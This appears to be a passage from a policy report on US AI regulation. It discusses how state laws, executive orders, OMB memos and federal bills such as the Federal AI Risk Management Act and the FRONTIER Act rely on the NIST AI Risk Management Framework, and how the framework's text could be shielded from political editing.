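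States usually reply that legislators need only make the basic policy choice and set limits, and can leave technical detail to experts. Colorado could have made this argument easily, because its legislators had chosen to prevent algorithmic discrimination and had treated the framework as one of several documents to consider. Texas also has a good answer, because a company can use the state's statutory defence without consulting a NIST document. In *Protz*, by contrast, the AMA's guide largely determined a worker's benefits.

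The objection would be much stronger against a state law that simply ordered companies to follow the latest version of the AI RMF. Unlike the AMA, NIST is a public agency, but it answers to a president rather than to any state's voters. The 2025 directive also weakens the appeal to expertise, because a state would find it harder to defend deferring to NIST's technical judgement if the White House had told NIST which subjects to delete.

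### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump moved against state AI laws more directly on 11 December 2025, in the executive order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". He told the US Attorney General to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also told the Secretary of Commerce to list those the administration considers onerous, and states with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. In the order, he criticised Colorado's 2024 act in particular, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

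An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override one by statute, and a court can strike one down, so the administration has to work through lawsuits, funding and federal regulation. The order still puts a state that relies on NIST in an odd position, because the Commerce Department, which is rewriting the framework through NIST, must also decide whether that state's law is onerous.

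The order probably added to the pressure for Colorado's repeal, but it is difficult to say how much. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says that signs of concern about overregulation led Colorado to form a bipartisan committee, whose recommendations became the new act. It lists the administration's efforts to preempt state laws among those signs, along with the European Union's decision to delay parts of its own AI law. But the effort to change Colorado's act was well under way before the President signed the order. EPIC notes that legislators had already tried to amend the act twice in 2025.

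The repeal has not ended the dispute. Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) that a federal proposal in July still named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after Governor Polis signed the repeal. Mills reported in October that xAI's lawsuit was continuing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the lawsuit could delay the new act as well.

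Texas's act gives the administration less to object to. Because it requires proof of intent, a developer doesn't have to alter a model's accurate predictions merely because they lead to unequal results. In his signing statement, Governor Abbott wrote that if federal law ultimately barred states from enforcing AI rules, he would tell state agencies to protect their federal funding. An executive order alone does not meet that condition, but an act of Congress could.

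## Federal proposals to make the framework binding, and the dispute over political control

Several members of Congress have proposed bills that would make the framework binding on federal agencies and the companies that supply them. A private lender that never sells to the government would have no new duties under these bills.

### The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act

Senators Jerry Moran, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the first version on 2 November 2023. Moran's office, in *Sens. Moran, Warner Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (2023), presented it as a way for the government to reduce its risks from AI while still benefiting from the technology. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in January 2024 with one other Democrat and two Republicans.

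Industry groups and academics pushed for the bill, arguing that the government should set an example for other users of AI, according to Axios' *Senate NIST AI bill gets House companion* (2024). Its endorsers included Microsoft, the software company Workday and the Enterprise Cloud Coalition, according to Ripon Advance's *Moran's bipartisan bill sets AI risk management guidelines for federal agencies*. Companies that sell software to many agencies would presumably rather meet one set of expectations than a different one at each. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rated the bill "cyber positive" in its *Cybersecurity Score* (2024).

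Lieu's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2024* (2024), would have given NIST a year to write guidance for agencies on using the framework. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, would then have had 180 days to require agencies to follow the framework and the guidance. Agency heads would have had to align their agencies' AI policies with both. National security systems were exempt.

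The bill would have applied to suppliers through federal purchasing. Before selling an agency a system that sorts disability claims, for example, a supplier would have had to attest that it met standards written by NIST. The contract would have given the agency enough access to data, models and parameters to test the system. The council that writes federal purchasing regulations would also have had a year after OMB's guidance to require "risk-based compliance with the framework". A supplier that knowingly lied in its attestation could have lost the contract and faced penalties under federal law for making false claims for government money.

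The sponsors addressed the framework's lack of thresholds by having NIST write more specific requirements. Their plan for gathering evidence was weaker, because it would require the government's chief auditor to study the framework's effect on agencies within a year of enactment. By then, NIST's guidance might have only just appeared, and OMB's could still be months away.

The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* (2023), lists no Senate action after the bill's introduction. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

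### The 2026 version

Lieu and two of his earlier co-sponsors, Zach Nunn and Don Beyer, tried again on 14 May 2026, ten months after the directive. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026) has nearly the same title as the old bill but works differently.

| | 2024 House bill | 2026 House bill |
|---|---|---|
| What NIST writes | Guidance on using the framework | Standards and guidelines with minimum requirements |
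| Tie to the framework | Agencies' policies must conform to it | Standards must be consistent with it, or with a federal equivalent, where practicable |
| Who makes the rules binding | OMB | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Suppliers | Must attest before a sale | Standards cover systems that contractors run for agencies |
| Deadline for the main rules | About 18 months | None |

Nothing in the body of the bill orders an agency to follow the framework, although the official title still says "to require Federal agencies to use" it and FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill* described the bill in those terms. Agencies would have a binding duty only after NIST wrote a standard, judged it ready and sent it to the Secretary, who would then have to make it compulsory. FedScoop also noted that a House task force co-led by Lieu concluded in 2024 that the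 framework "is not a standards document". That may be why the new bill has NIST write standards instead.

AGORA's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* (2023), a copy of the Senate bill, defines the framework as NIST AI 100-1 "or any successor document", and both House bills use the same words. So after the White House had told NIST to edit the framework, Lieu, Nunn and Beyer kept a definition that covers later versions.

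The sponsors did drop another phrase. Under the 2024 bill, NIST was to help agencies reduce risks "to people and the planet", while the 2026 bill refers only to risks "caused by agency implementation". The sponsors may have wanted to avoid a subject close to climate change, which the directive names, or they may simply have tidied the wording.

The 2026 bill would use the existing law on federal information systems, which lets the President personally disapprove or modify a standard but requires a published notice. The same section of that law also makes the Secretary act "subject to direction by the President", and it requires no notice of such direction. A president could therefore block an AI standard without public notice before the Secretary issued it.

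The Secretary also has discretion over which standards are binding. Minimum security standards are binding automatically, but the Secretary makes others compulsory only as far as necessary to improve the "efficiency of operation or security" of federal systems. A standard on hacking meets that test more easily than one on bias. A Secretary who disliked a bias standard could issue it as optional guidance, arguing that unfair results have little to do with efficiency or security.

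### What the White House has required without Congress

Agencies already have binding rules on AI, written by OMB. In March 2024, OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, which ordered agencies to test, assess and monitor AI that could affect people's safety or rights, and to stop using systems that did not meet these requirements unless they had a waiver or an extension. OMB encouraged agencies to adopt further practices from the NIST framework but did not require them to follow it.

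OMB replaced that memo in April 2025 with M-25-21. The new memo merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies a year to apply a shorter set of minimum practices, including testing before use, impact assessments and human oversight. Compliance again depended on OMB's own list rather than the framework, so NIST could delete Measure 2.11 without changing what the memo required. The Action Plan praised OMB for "reducing onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration".

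President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" affects private suppliers through federal purchasing. The White House's Action Plan (AGORA's copy) says the government should buy only from language-model developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The order, which does not mention the NIST framework, sets two principles for the models that agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and names DEI as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. In December 2025, OMB told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to ask suppliers for documentation about their models.

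The President therefore doesn't need a binding NIST document to set terms for agencies or their suppliers. OMB rewrote the rules for agencies about a year after first issuing them, without a vote in Congress. A statute like Lieu's 2024 bill could have made those rules somewhat more stable, because a new president could have influenced the framework's contents but could not have repealed the duty to use one.

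### The frontier bills of 2026

Much of the debate in Congress this year has been about a different group, the few companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models.

In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have written NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and had it lead work on standards, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Later that month the House science committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill on the center, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Writing the center into law would make it harder to abolish, but would not by itself stop a president from influencing what it publishes.

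The draft's three-year preemption of state laws was more contentious. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), it covered laws on developing AI models, such as California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, but not laws on using the models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal proposal yet on frontier safety but "net-negative as written" because of the preemption.

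Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July with two more sponsors from each party, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Under this version, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the binding rules, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office. The largest developers would each have to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", meaning the company's own safety plan, not the NIST document. The summary does not name the AI RMF, but each plan would have to draw on "widely-accepted" national and international frameworks, which could well include NIST's.

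The under secretary would have 180 days to publish a proposal, take comments and set minimum requirements for these plans. This authority is considerable, because a violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, although Trahan's office described it as narrow. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary, so the new rules would come from the same department that is revising the framework, though by a more public process.

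The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in certain areas, including transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It left alone state laws on how companies use AI, so a law like Colorado's could have continued to refer to NIST. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, still objected to the preemption and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

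By December the leading proposals had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the news outlet Transformer, compared three of them and found that each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and none would override stronger state laws. One is a further revision of the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Schiff had praised a similar idea, independent monitors, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

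These bills cover developers of frontier models, so they would not replace the framework for a hospital or lender that uses an ordinary model. But they would make the Commerce Department much more powerful. If Congress passed one, it would matter to some of the country's largest companies who can rewrite the department's standards.

### Who should control the text

Except where they name someone, the arguments that follow are the author's own.

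Critics of a mandate can object that it would let each administration change people's legal duties by editing the framework. This objection is weak if the mandate binds federal agencies, because they work for the President and OMB already rewrites their rules. It is stronger for suppliers, who may have designed a product around one edition and then have to sell it under the next. It is strongest for private companies with no government contract, because they normally get a new legal duty only when a legislature passes a law or an agency completes a rulemaking, and NIST can edit the framework without either.

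Under a mandate, NIST could also lose some of the trust it earned by writing voluntary guidance. A company can speak fairly openly about its failures to an agency that cannot punish it. If every subcategory might become a legal duty, companies would have reason to send lawyers instead of engineers and to argue for vague wording. NIST's recent edits to its profile for chip manufacturers suggest that it thinks companies care whether its guidance is voluntary.

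The cybersecurity precedent suggests that binding only agencies would do limited damage. NIST has kept developing the Cybersecurity Framework for private industry since it became mandatory for agencies. But that is weak evidence about the effects of a mandate on private companies, which nobody has tried with either framework.

Keeping the AI framework voluntary has not kept politics out of it. The White House issued the directive when no federal law required anyone to follow the framework. A mandate would make such instructions more consequential and would probably lead more people to lobby for them.

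Supporters of political control can reply that it is legitimate because some of the disputed questions are partly about values, such as whether an AI team should be demographically diverse or how much accuracy a lender should give up for more equal results. NIST's scientists have no special claim to settle such questions, and voters can remove a president but not a NIST employee. This is a good argument for letting elected officials decide what the law should require, but a weaker one for letting them do it by editing guidance. Congress is also elected, and it usually makes agencies explain themselves in public before they change a binding rule.

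Supporters can also say that the edits may be small. On the narrow reading of the directive, hardly anyone's duties would change under any law. But a mandate to follow the latest version would give every later president the same power. A president who cared about climate change could have NIST expand Measure 2.12 into detailed energy limits, and companies would have to meet them. People who welcome the 2025 directive therefore also have reason to want limits on such a mandate.

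### Protections a statute could add

Congress could protect the content of a binding framework in several ways.

If the law named a fixed edition, version 1.0, later edits to the framework would not change what the law requires. But the law would go out of date quickly, because AI changes every few months. NIST finished version 1.0 before companies began to use AI agents widely. The OCC, which supervises national banks, expects its own new AI framework for bank examiners to change regularly and calls it a "living document". Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He was arguing for verifiers, but his point also applies to a fixed edition.

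Congress could reduce this drawback by letting an agency adopt a newer edition of the framework through a formal rule. Federal regulations that incorporate an outside document already work roughly this way. They cover only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register approved, and the agency has to act again to adopt a later one.

Congress could list the subjects that the framework must cover, as it did in 2020 with fairness and bias. NIST could not then delete a subject, but it could still cut its coverage of that subject to a sentence. To prevent that, Congress would have to write the duty itself into law, for example by requiring lenders to compare error rates between groups once a year. Colorado's 2024 act came close to this. Such a law would be politically difficult because legislators would have to agree on the subjects that the parties dispute, and a later Congress might find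 a bad requirement hard to repeal.

Congress could require NIST to publish a draft, take comments and explain its decision before any change became legally binding. Another section of the U.S. Code already gives the public a chance to comment on proposed federal information security standards, but Lieu's 2026 bill does not expressly require the same for AI standards. A full rulemaking would protect companies better than a comment period alone, because they could ask a court to set aside a change that the agency had failed to justify.

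A determined administration could still go through the steps and make the deletion, and the process would slow useful updates as much as political ones. But the White House would have to give reasons, and its reasons for the 2025 directive might not have held up well, since a commenter would soon have pointed out that version 1.0 never mentions misinformation.

If companies could follow ISO/IEC 42001 instead of the NIST framework, they would not depend on NIST's edits. But they would tend to choose the least demanding standard, so someone would have to judge which standards are equivalent, and that person could be a political appointee. In Lieu's 2026 bill, the only alternative to the framework is a functionally equivalent "Federal standard", which gives NIST some flexibility but leaves the choice entirely within the executive branch.

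Congress could give control of the framework's text to an independent body, either a commission whose members serve fixed terms or a private standards organisation. A commission would be slower to set up and less accountable to voters, and the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. A private body would be outside the President's control, but its largest members might be the companies that have to follow the standard. Giving it control would also revive the objection that succeeded in *Protz*, that legislators had let a private group write the law.

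The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to get full independence. It would have required the largest developers to hire outside verifiers to assess their safety plans, but the under secretary would have licensed the verifiers and written the rules for them.
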